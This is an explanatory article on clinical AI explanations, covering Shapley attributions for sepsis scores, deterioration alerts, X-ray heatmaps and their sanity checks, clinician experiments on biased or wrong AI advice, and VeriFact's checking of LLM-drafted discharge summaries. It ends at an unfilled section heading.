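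This counts against the view that clinicians need an explanation of the model, but less against the view that they need something to check. The same physicians put great weight on examining the patient, and one from the emergency department remarked that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." The study had only 20 participants, all volunteers from one hospital that had accepted the system unusually well, and several of the researchers had helped to develop TREWS. It also recorded what clinicians thought influenced them, which people often misjudge.

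### Dividing a score among its inputs

Stars show which inputs mattered, but not how much. Many systems try to measure each input's contribution with Shapley values, a feature attribution method from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In a sepsis model, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a starting risk.

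Suppose that a model uses only lactate and heart rate. With neither known, it puts a patient's risk at 5%. With lactate alone the risk is 15%, with heart rate alone it is 10%, and with both it is 30%. How much each input adds depends on which one the model learns first, so the method takes every possible order and averages them:

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
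| Heart rate first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

Lactate therefore receives 15 percentage points and heart rate 10. Together with the starting risk of 5, they add up to the patient's 30%. The general formula for input i, in a model with n inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the risk when the model is given only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is how much i then adds to the risk. A model with 31 inputs has more than two billion possible subsets of inputs, so in practice the software estimates the answer from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

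A display might read, "Sepsis risk 30%. Lactate 4.1 mmol/L: +15 points. Heart rate 118: +10 points." The doctor can check the lactate value (normal is below about 2) by opening the laboratory result, making sure it belongs to this patient, seeing when the nurse took the sample, and looking for a newer result. She may also know that the patient had a seizure an hour earlier, which can raise lactate without any infection. She can't check the "+15 points" this way because no test result or note contains it. To reproduce it, she would need to run the model.

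Lactate's 15 points include 5 that also depend on heart rate. Lactate adds 10 points on its own, and heart rate adds 5. Another 10 appear only when the model has both values, and the method splits them evenly. The even split is a reasonable convention for dividing a shared gain, but it isn't based on a medical finding. The 15 points also don't mean that the patient's risk would fall by 15 points if her lactate returned to normal, or that lactate is the cause of the danger, though a busy reader might assume so.

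The engineers also choose the starting risk. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a reference group of patients, known as the baseline. The 5% above might be the average risk across all the wards. If the engineers used intensive care patients instead, who often have a raised lactate anyway, the model might give 20% with neither input known, 22% with lactate alone, 26% with heart rate alone and still 30% with both. Lactate would then add 2 points if it came first and 4 if it came second, for an average of 3. Heart rate would average 7. The patient, the model and the 30% are all the same, but heart rate is now at the top of the list. Both lists are correct, because one compares her with a typical hospital patient and the other with a typical patient in intensive care. Clinicians can't tell which comparison they are seeing unless the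 display shows the baseline, and anyone who wants to reproduce the number later will need a log of it.

A different method can give different numbers even with the same baseline. The TREWS method replaces one value at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. If replacing a value with the average has the same effect as not knowing it, replacing lactate lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, a change of 20 points, and replacing heart rate lowers it from 30% to 15%, a change of 15 points. These changes add up to 35 points, although the patient's risk is only 25 points above the starting risk, because the method counts the shared 10 points twice.

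The two methods differ more when inputs overlap. Suppose a model uses two measures of blood pressure that nearly always fall together. The predicted risk is 5% with neither known, and 25% with either one or both. Replacing one measure doesn't change the risk, because the model still has the other, so the TREWS method gives each measure zero, while Shapley values give each 10 percentage points. If low blood pressure is the whole reason for a patient's alert, a screen with room for three reasons might list it first using Shapley values and leave it out using the TREWS method.

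### When ordering a test raises the score

Some of the data a sepsis model learns from reflects clinicians' decisions rather than the patient's body. Doctors order a lactate test mostly when they are worried about a patient. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the test, and 30 of those 100 turn out to have sepsis, compared with 18 of the 900 who were not tested. A model given only the test orders, not the results, can separate a group with a 30% risk from one with a 2% risk. If a model can use the orders, a lactate order may raise the score before the laboratory receives the blood, and may keep it raised when the result comes back normal.

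A score can reflect clinicians' suspicions even without an input called "lactate ordered". Decision trees can send patients with a blank value down a different branch from everyone else. Epic's version 2 also uses medicines and procedures as inputs, and these record what clinicians have decided to do. Kamran and colleagues found that version 1's accuracy disappeared when they excluded the period after treatment began, as one would expect if it had relied on such clues. This doesn't prove that it did, because patients also become more obviously ill over the same period.

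A missing measurement can also raise a score. Nurses often ask patients to rate their pain, and the field may be left blank if a patient is too drowsy to answer. If many such patients in the old records had sepsis, the model will learn to associate a blank with sepsis, even though a field may also be blank because the nurse was busy with someone else. A missing measurement can also keep a score too low, which is probably more dangerous. If nobody suspects that a patient has sepsis, nobody orders a lactate test, the missing result keeps the score low, and the low score becomes another reason not to suspect sepsis.

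Suppose a doctor is worried about a patient and orders a lactate test and blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. Ten minutes later, a sepsis alert appears. She may take it as independent confirmation of her concern, even though her orders helped raise the score. An ordinary list of attributions wouldn't show her this, because "Lactate: +15 points" could refer to the result, the fact that someone ordered the test, or both.

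A better display would separate the two. It could read, "Lactate ordered 05:50, no result yet. The order itself raised this score," or, for the drowsy patient, "Pain score not recorded since 22:00. The missing entry raised this score." Engineers can check the stated effect on the score by rerunning the model without the order or with the missing entry filled in. The doctor can check the order herself, since it has a time and a name on it, possibly her own. The display should also mark any value that the software has filled in. Some models replace a missing lactate with an average, and showing this as "Lactate 1.4" would wrongly imply that the test had been done.

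### Clinicians faced with two explanations

Most clinicians see one explanation per alert and have no reason to suspect that another method would have produced a different one. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units explanations produced by two methods. The tool they studied predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's ordinary early warning system. For each of two real cases in which the prediction had been correct, they displayed the three main factors according to each method.

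In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other method didn't list that sign. In the second case, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently. These differences mostly didn't trouble the clinicians. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same decision, and six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse said they would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding the cause was the staff's job anyway. Three of the 14 thought ambiguous factors could confuse people.

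That attitude is sensible when the alert is right, as it always was in this study. When an alert is wrong, Fok and Weld's worry about credible reasons for bad answers applies, and there is some support for it in the interviews. Twelve participants said or implied that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred one of the methods because it fitted their existing beliefs. Clinicians who judge an explanation this way are testing whether it is plausible, and they will tend to accept a list that confirms their first impression.

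The researchers' standard has a similar weakness. They treated an explanation as more correct if it named the vital sign that later set off the alarm. But a model can predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising breathing rate, and a faithful explanation would then name breathing rate and be rated less correct. Neither the clinicians' judgments nor a comparison with the alarm could establish which method described the model accurately.

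Ten participants asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in breathing rate over several hours, and had little use for facts like the length of the stay. Clinicians can also verify a trend by checking it against the chart. Seven participants wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Rahman and colleagues suggest, consistent with the TREWS interviews, that explanations matter most when a tool is new or its user is inexperienced, and less once people have seen how it performs.

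### Automatic alerts and lower mortality in New Jersey

If clinicians can do without explanations, perhaps hospitals should focus on getting someone to the bedside. The best recent evidence for this is a study of the Epic Deterioration Index by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in July 2026. It compares high-risk patients, those with scores above 60, before and after 11 hospitals introduced the alerts. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that the study included 23,132 patients and that the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

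The alerts notified the rapid response team automatically, and the team assessed the patient and decided what to do. With the alerts, the share of high-risk stays in which the team was called into action rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The suppression rules account for some of the remaining 62.5%, and staff presumably decided that others did not need a visit.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" that the alerts drove the fall in deaths, which goes too far. The study compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could also have affected the results. The unadjusted figures correspond to a fall of about 24% in the odds of death. Adjusting for differences between the patients removed roughly a quarter of that apparent benefit, and there may be other differences the researchers could not measure. Who counted as high risk could also have changed. If staff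 who knew about the alerts checked vital signs more often, they would have caught more brief peaks above 60 in patients who were not very ill. Adding those patients to the group would lower its death rate without saving anyone. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and the notifications to the response team.

Other research makes a real benefit more believable. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examines the same score on four general wards of one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022, where an alert prompted the nurse and physician to assess the patient together. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise be nearly identical. Among 963 patients, those above the threshold were about 10 percentage points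 less likely to need a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care, or to have a cardiac arrest, with a margin of error from about 1 to 20 points. This design avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the study did not show a fall in deaths.

Neither study compared alerts that gave reasons with alerts that didn't, so neither tested whether clinicians need to see the evidence. The New Jersey text messages included the "primary reason for the alert," according to a 2024 Becker's report published while the group was still evaluating the rollout. The New Jersey study therefore can't support the claim that unexplained alerts save lives. But its results make it hard to argue that a hospital must show a full account of the model before an alert can do any good, because one line of explanation seems to have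 been enough here.

How much supporting evidence an alert needs depends on its purpose. A deterioration alert sends a trained team to see a patient, and examining the patient gives them better evidence than anything on a screen. If the alert is wrong, the team loses perhaps 15 minutes. An alert to give or stop a drug would need more support, because following it blindly could cause harm. Urgency matters too, because a team can't spend ten minutes reading about a patient who may be about to collapse. US law gives particular attention to time-critical software.

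The New Jersey hospitals also probably did not need a model this opaque. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores in seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Three were commercial AI products, and three were simple scores that a nurse can add up from a chart. The best was an AI product, with an AUROC of 0.895. But the Epic Deterioration Index got 0.808, slightly less than the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, which gives fixed points for each vital sign. A nurse can check all of those points in under a minute. Nobody has yet shown that the New Jersey arrangement would work less well with that score in place of Epic's, and this would be fairly cheap to test. A second trial could keep the score the same and send half of the teams the measurements behind each alert, then count how often the teams in each half went to patients who needed their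 help.

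## AI flags on chest X-rays

An X-ray flag should be easier for a doctor to check than a sepsis score, which requires her to look up measurements in several parts of the record. Most of the evidence for an X-ray flag is one image that she can open on the same screen. If software flags a possible pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a collapsed lung, she can look for the thin line where the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall.

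The usual aid is a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image said to have influenced the model. If the map is accurate, it might reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant. It might also show the doctor where to look, so that she can judge the lung for herself even if the map misrepresents the model. Experiments with clinicians give little support for the first benefit and only slightly more for the second.

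### How software computes a heatmap

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An image model puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each possible finding. The arithmetic depends on millions of other numbers, called weights. Developers set these by running the model on labelled X-rays and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

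The simplest kind of heatmap shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. For an image x and a score S, the map E is:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and the model's score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. Brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the score by 3, and brightening the second raises it by 0.5. These two numbers are the gradients, and the map gives the first pixel a stronger colour because its gradient is larger. In a real model the gradients differ from image to image, and the software computes them all at once by working backwards through the layers. The maps often look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients.

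Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in medical imaging, produces smoother maps by using the model's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels. By that point the model has reduced the X-ray to a coarse grid, often seven squares by seven, and holds a number for how strongly each of many learned patterns appears in each square. Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each pattern to estimate how much it raises or lowers the score, and then adds up:

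heat in a square = Σ (pattern's effect on the score) × (pattern's strength in that square)

For example, one pattern might roughly match cloudy lung and have an effect of 0.8 on the pneumonia score, while another matches sharp bone edges and has an effect of −0.3. A square where their strengths are 5 and 1 scores 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.7 and gets a strong colour. A square where they are 0 and 4 scores −1.2. Grad-CAM sets negative results to zero, so that square stays uncoloured. The software then stretches the grid of squares over the X-ray and smooths the edges.

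An adult chest X-ray is roughly 35 cm wide, so each of the seven squares across the colour map covers about 5 cm, enough for some lung, two ribs and a monitoring wire. The map can't show which of these contributed to the finding, and it leaves out anything that counted against it. Because software usually rescales the colours so that the hottest spot in each image is red, an X-ray with a pneumonia score of 5% can look as alarming as one with 95%.

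Heatmaps are least useful when the software reports that it found nothing. If it reports a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, a doctor can check by looking there. A report of no pneumothorax applies to all of both lungs, so highlighting one area cannot support it.

### Heatmaps from scrambled models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain, 2018) found that some popular heatmaps had almost nothing to do with the model they were supposed to explain. Everything a model has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers makes its output worthless and should also change any map that explains the model. The group randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output end back to the image, and compared the maps at each step.

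Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed when the researchers scrambled the model's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients and gives a crisper picture, did not change however badly the researchers scrambled the model. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, but the information about which pixels raised or lowered the score quickly became random.

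A second test used a model trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The model could memorise these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the model had learned to recognise it.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the edges of the lungs. Doctors examine all of these, so the map would look sensible, and they could not tell by eye that it was unrelated to the model.

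The randomisation tests are less decisive than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, so whether a method passes depends partly on the images. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the "correct" map for a model looks like.

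Passing the tests doesn't show that a map is useful either. A program that turned a model's weights into a meaningless pattern of coloured dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 test to a newer type of image model and finds that its maps change greatly when the weights do. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

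### Heatmaps and doctors' markings

Researchers also compare heatmaps with regions that doctors have outlined by hand. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the outline. Other measures calculate how much of the outlined area the map highlights. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) applies the pointing game to Grad-CAM maps of photographed skin lesions.

Suppose radiologists outline the pneumonia on 100 X-rays, and the heat map's hottest point falls inside the outline on 70. On the other 30, the map may have highlighted an area the model didn't rely on, or it may have correctly shown that the model relied on something other than the pneumonia, such as a breathing tube. Some of the 70 hits may be luck, since a large area of pneumonia is easy to hit. The hit rate therefore can't establish whether a map shows what the model relied on, but it is a reasonable measure for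 a doctor who only wants to know where to look.

By 2026, researchers had published many evaluations of medical heatmaps, but few were rigorous. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the second increase could easily be due to chance.

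Different displays may also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that estimates how far a cancer has spread, found that one type of explanation let radiologists check individual tumours but not how the software used them to assign a stage. A radiologist could therefore confirm every highlighted tumour and still miss a staging error.

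### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

In JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a faulty model. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could not breathe well enough to get the oxygen they needed. For each patient, participants used symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were present.

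Participants judged the first two cases without AI and got 73% of their judgements right. The next six cases came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly assigned group of 226 participants also saw a heatmap on the X-ray, and the other 231 did not. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

| AI prediction | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
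|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model and no heatmap, accuracy fell from the 73% baseline to about 62%, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 lost percentage points, an improvement that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant.

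Jabbour had expected the heatmaps to expose the bias, because on these X-rays the colour lay entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. An example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* suggests why they did not. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age. To see the problem, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay on bone, connect thin bone with old age, and realise that the model was using age instead of signs of infection. The ribs also overlap the lungs on an ordinary chest X-ray, so colour on a rib usually covers lung too, and a clinician who assumed the model was using the lung would have seen nothing odd. A clinician who spotted the problem would still have had to diagnose the patient from the beginning,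 since an 80-year-old might have pneumonia anyway.

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), was more optimistic. It describes a model that relied on pacemakers to identify heart failure, and suggests that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the result. Clinicians may find a pacemaker even harder to dismiss than thin bone, because many people with pacemakers do have heart failure.

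The 2023 experiment was an online survey of hospital generalists, who were younger than average and did not have to treat a real patient. A radiologist, or an engineer looking through hundreds of heatmaps from the same model, might notice that the colour kept falling on bone. That would be a good reason to use heatmaps to test a model before a hospital buys it, but it wouldn't help a clinician who sees only one patient's heatmap.

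### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

If clinicians can't spot a wrong prediction, the software could try to withhold it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and similar cases of respiratory failure. When the software withheld its prediction for a disease, it displayed "the model defers to you" and still showed its predictions for the others.

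When the AI was likely to be wrong, clinicians working without it chose the right treatment 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and was 55% when the software hid them. Hiding the predictions brought the rate of unnecessary treatment back to 41%, close to the 40% without AI. But it did not reduce how often clinicians failed to give a needed treatment, which was 42% with the predictions hidden, 41% with them shown and 31% without AI.

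Many participants seem to have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The "no evidence found" flag on a discharge summary could mislead clinicians in the same way. Experience with decision support may help. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used it before and by 13 among those who had not, but the study was too small to test this difference properly.

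The software in this experiment also hid every wrong prediction, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which ones to hide. Software in a hospital would not have those diagnoses, so it would have to estimate which predictions were wrong and would leave some of them on the screen.

### Boxes compared with example images

A display can also point to the finding itself. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a 2024 experiment published in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, opening the image before seeing advice that was said to come from an AI. The advice was right for six images and wrong for two.

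Half of the study used "local" explanations, which were boxes drawn around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. The other half used "global" explanations, which described how the software worked in general. The software compared each X-ray with a typical example of the diagnosis, and the physician saw the two side by side. When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples.

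The largest gaps were for two findings that are easy to overlook. For a broken rib, physicians given correct advice were right 64% of the time with a box and 46% with an example. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. This makes sense if the physicians used the boxes to check the advice. A box narrows the search for a thin crack to a few centimetres of bone, whereas an example of another patient's broken rib leaves the physician to search all 24 ribs.

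Boxes did not protect physicians from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, too close to tell apart. One X-ray showed a pneumothorax on the right, and 97% of physicians identified it when the advice was correct. When the software instead reported pneumonia in the lower right lung, only 15 of 57 identified the pneumothorax. A box around the supposed pneumonia lets a physician check for pneumonia there, but it also draws attention away from the air around the lung. When the software called the X-ray with the hiatus hernia normal, 10 of 48 physicians still found the hernia.

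Nobody read these images without advice, so the experiment can't show how much harm the wrong advice did, or whether either explanation was better than none. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between boxes and examples.

Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 on advice with an example. The researchers combined this time with whether the physician agreed to measure "simple trust", or how quickly a physician agrees with the advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. They made no clear difference to how useful physicians rated the advice or how confident they felt, so asking physicians which display they preferred would not have revealed the effect. Quick agreement could mean that a physician looked in the box and confirmed the finding, or that she didn't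 look at all. Timing alone can't show which happened, but eye tracking gives a better indication.

### Tracking where readers look

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded the eye movements of 56 people with clinical training: 26 medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 senior physicians. Each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). AI advice appeared beside every image and was wrong for six of them. Nobody told the participants how often to expect errors.

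Half of the participants had a "View evidence" button. It opened a card naming a region to inspect and a sign to look for there, such as blunting of the costophrenic angle (the sharp corner at the bottom of the lung that fluid tends to fill). The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or second opinion, so participants had to look at the X-ray again to use it. Han and colleagues call this a verifiable explanation.

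When the advice was wrong, participants with the button looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often, and looked at the image for longer:

| With wrong advice | Card available | No card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between advice and image | 8.52 | 6.04 |
| Time looking at the image | 5.12 s | 4.26 s |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| Correctly rejected the advice | 56.5% | 51.2% |

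The first two differences are statistically reliable and were larger when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The card group spent an extra 0.86 seconds on the X-ray, but they also took longer over the whole decision, and the share of their time spent on the image was no larger.

More looking is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean better diagnosis, since a person may look back and forth because she is confused rather than because she is comparing the advice with the image. Each group made about 168 judgements with wrong advice, so the last row amounts to roughly 95 correct rejections against 86. Nine extra successes among 28 people could easily be chance. A study would need nearly 1,400 such judgements in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, even if every judgement were independent. Han and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence of better diagnosis.

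The absolute figures are also poor. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would reject wrong advice half the time. Participants without the card did about that well, and those with it did slightly better. The researchers had avoided very obvious cases, and nearly half of the participants were students, so hospital specialists might do better. But if a reader can't tell a blunted angle from a normal one, a card that directs her to the angle prompts her to look again but doesn't tell her whether it is blunted.

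Some details make even the eye movements harder to interpret. The card group contained 15 students and the other group 11, and less experienced readers may look back and forth more anyway. Everyone received wrong advice on the same six images, so those images may have drawn more attention simply because they were harder to read. Advice counted as wrong if it contradicted the image's label in a public collection of X-rays, and the researchers did not treat that label as an independent diagnosis.

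Neither this experiment nor the one with boxes can test whether an explanation faithfully reports a model's computation, because no model made the judgements shown on screen. Han and colleagues wrote the advice beforehand and created the errors by reversing the correct answer. In the other experiment, radiologists produced the boxes and chose the examples to imitate a good AI system. The results show how people respond to explanations that point to a sensible place chosen by a person. A real model's explanations might point somewhere else.

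A more informative trial would use a working model, show the model's own boxes to half of the readers who receive its advice, and include enough of its real mistakes to measure how many each group caught. It would also need a group without AI. Otherwise, the boxes could appear to help readers reject bad advice even if those readers did worse than they would have without the advice.

### Clinicians and lay people judging skin photographs

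*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) is one of the largest recent comparisons of explanations, though it used photographs of skin instead of X-rays. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the design in detail. The study is relevant to checking AI output because every participant could see the source evidence, the photograph, and because the AI predictions and heatmaps came from real models.

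In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each person saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

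| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped people most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, whereas helping them check its predictions should have reduced the harm from wrong ones. The heatmap made hardly any difference in either case.

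The LLM's faulty reasons often referred to things that a person could see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." Anyone could compare the two halves and find some truth in this, but harmless moles can be uneven too, so an uneven shape doesn't confirm cancer. A lay person who checks the explanation may not realise that they haven't checked the diagnosis, which they aren't able to do.

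In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to identify a much wider range of skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the LLM's reasons, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the reasons, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

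Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resistant to the AI's errors. The physicians probably did know enough to reject some bad reasons, but they started at only 11.5% accuracy, which left very little room to fall. The lay people started at about 70% on an easier, two-choice task. We therefore can't tell from this result whether training protects people from a persuasive explanation. In the X-ray experiments, where clinicians started with much higher accuracy, wrong advice lowered it considerably.

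When the AI's prediction was wrong, physicians and lay people both did worse if they saw it before giving their own answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* suggests that software should make users commit to a first opinion before it shows them any AI output. Looking at the image first may not be enough. The physicians in the experiment with boxes all opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, but they didn't have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their final answers were wrong.

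## Checking AI-written hospital summaries against the patient record

The evidence for a hospital discharge summary may be spread across dozens of notes by different people, whereas a radiologist can check an X-ray flag against one image. Language models now draft some of these summaries. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot in one unit at Sequoia Hospital, where the drafts were safe and errors were rare. Physicians reported less burnout, though they saved less time than they believed. TechTarget quotes researchers who found that such drafts left out some relevant details, but that physicians could identify the gaps during review. Safety therefore depends on how well physicians review the drafts, and a thorough review takes a long time.

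*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from Stanford that does much of this checking automatically. The program compares each statement in a summary with the patient's notes, like the checker in the invented apixaban case, and gives a verdict with a reason.

### From a summary to a list of verdicts

VeriFact first splits the summary into statements. The researchers tested it with whole sentences and with claims, which are short statements that each assert one thing. An LLM rewrites the text into claims, producing about 2.2 per sentence on average.

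The software splits the patient's notes in the same way. It stores each piece in a database as a "fact", whether or not it is true, along with the note type, author type, date and time.

For each statement, the software then runs two searches for the most relevant facts. One compares meanings, using a model that converts every statement and fact into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction". The other search looks for shared words. Another model then reads the combined results alongside the statement and ranks them by relevance. The top 50 go to the next step, or fewer if the researchers set a lower limit.

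An LLM judge then compares the statement with the facts and chooses one of three verdicts: "Supported" if the facts fully support the statement, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if they do not mention it. The judge is instructed to treat the facts as correct and to give a short reason for its verdict.

The doctor gets a score sheet with the percentage of statements that received each verdict, followed by the individual verdicts and reasons. Chung and colleagues do not list the retrieved facts among these outputs, although the software has them. A doctor would need those facts to check whether each reason matches the notes.

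### A flag about a breathing tube

The preprint describes a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. An LLM summarised his stay in six sentences. VeriFact extracted 30 claims from the summary and marked 27 Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed.

According to the summary, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and an intubated patient has a breathing tube. VeriFact split this sentence into two claims. It did not flag the one about vasopressors but marked "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" as Not Supported. The judge's explanation cited the nursing notes, which recorded that staff had intubated him for a procedure, that he returned to intensive care with the tube in place, and that they removed it shortly afterwards.

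The flag is useful because a family doctor who read the draft would have believed that the man had been too ill to breathe unaided. The hospital doctor can check the flag quickly if she can open the nursing notes, which have dates and times. She may still decide that the draft was partly right, because a patient in septic shock might need a tube for a procedure that a healthier patient could have under sedation. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the four displayed facts about the tube have the same time and note type and so may come from one nurse's note. Two of them are identical except that one has "procedure" and the other "procedures".

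The other two flags are less consistent. The summary included a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and VeriFact marked this Not Supported because it did not appear in the facts. Under its own definitions, VeriFact should have marked it Not Addressed, as it did the claim that the man had been vomiting, which was also missing from the facts.

The order of the retrieved facts can also change the verdict. In another of the preprint's examples, the software retrieved seven facts to check the statement that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had written that he took Ambien instead of his methadone, while physicians had attributed his mental state to an infection. The judge answered Not Supported and cited the infection when the facts were sorted by relevance, but answered Supported and cited the nurse's note when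 they were sorted by date. The note records that he took the pill, but not that it caused his confusion.

Both reasons sound sensible, but a doctor who saw only the second would not know that the patient's physicians had blamed an infection. A list of all seven facts would show her this at once. On average, the order of the facts made only a small difference to VeriFact's accuracy, but it can still change the verdict a doctor sees for a particular patient.

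One sample answer in the judge's instructions gives a reasonable verdict for the wrong reason. It rejects a claim of poorly controlled diabetes on the grounds that the patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was normal at 6.8%. That figure does count against poor control, but doctors usually diagnose diabetes from 6.5%, so a doctor who relied on the explanation would be misled about what is normal.

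### How the researchers tested VeriFact

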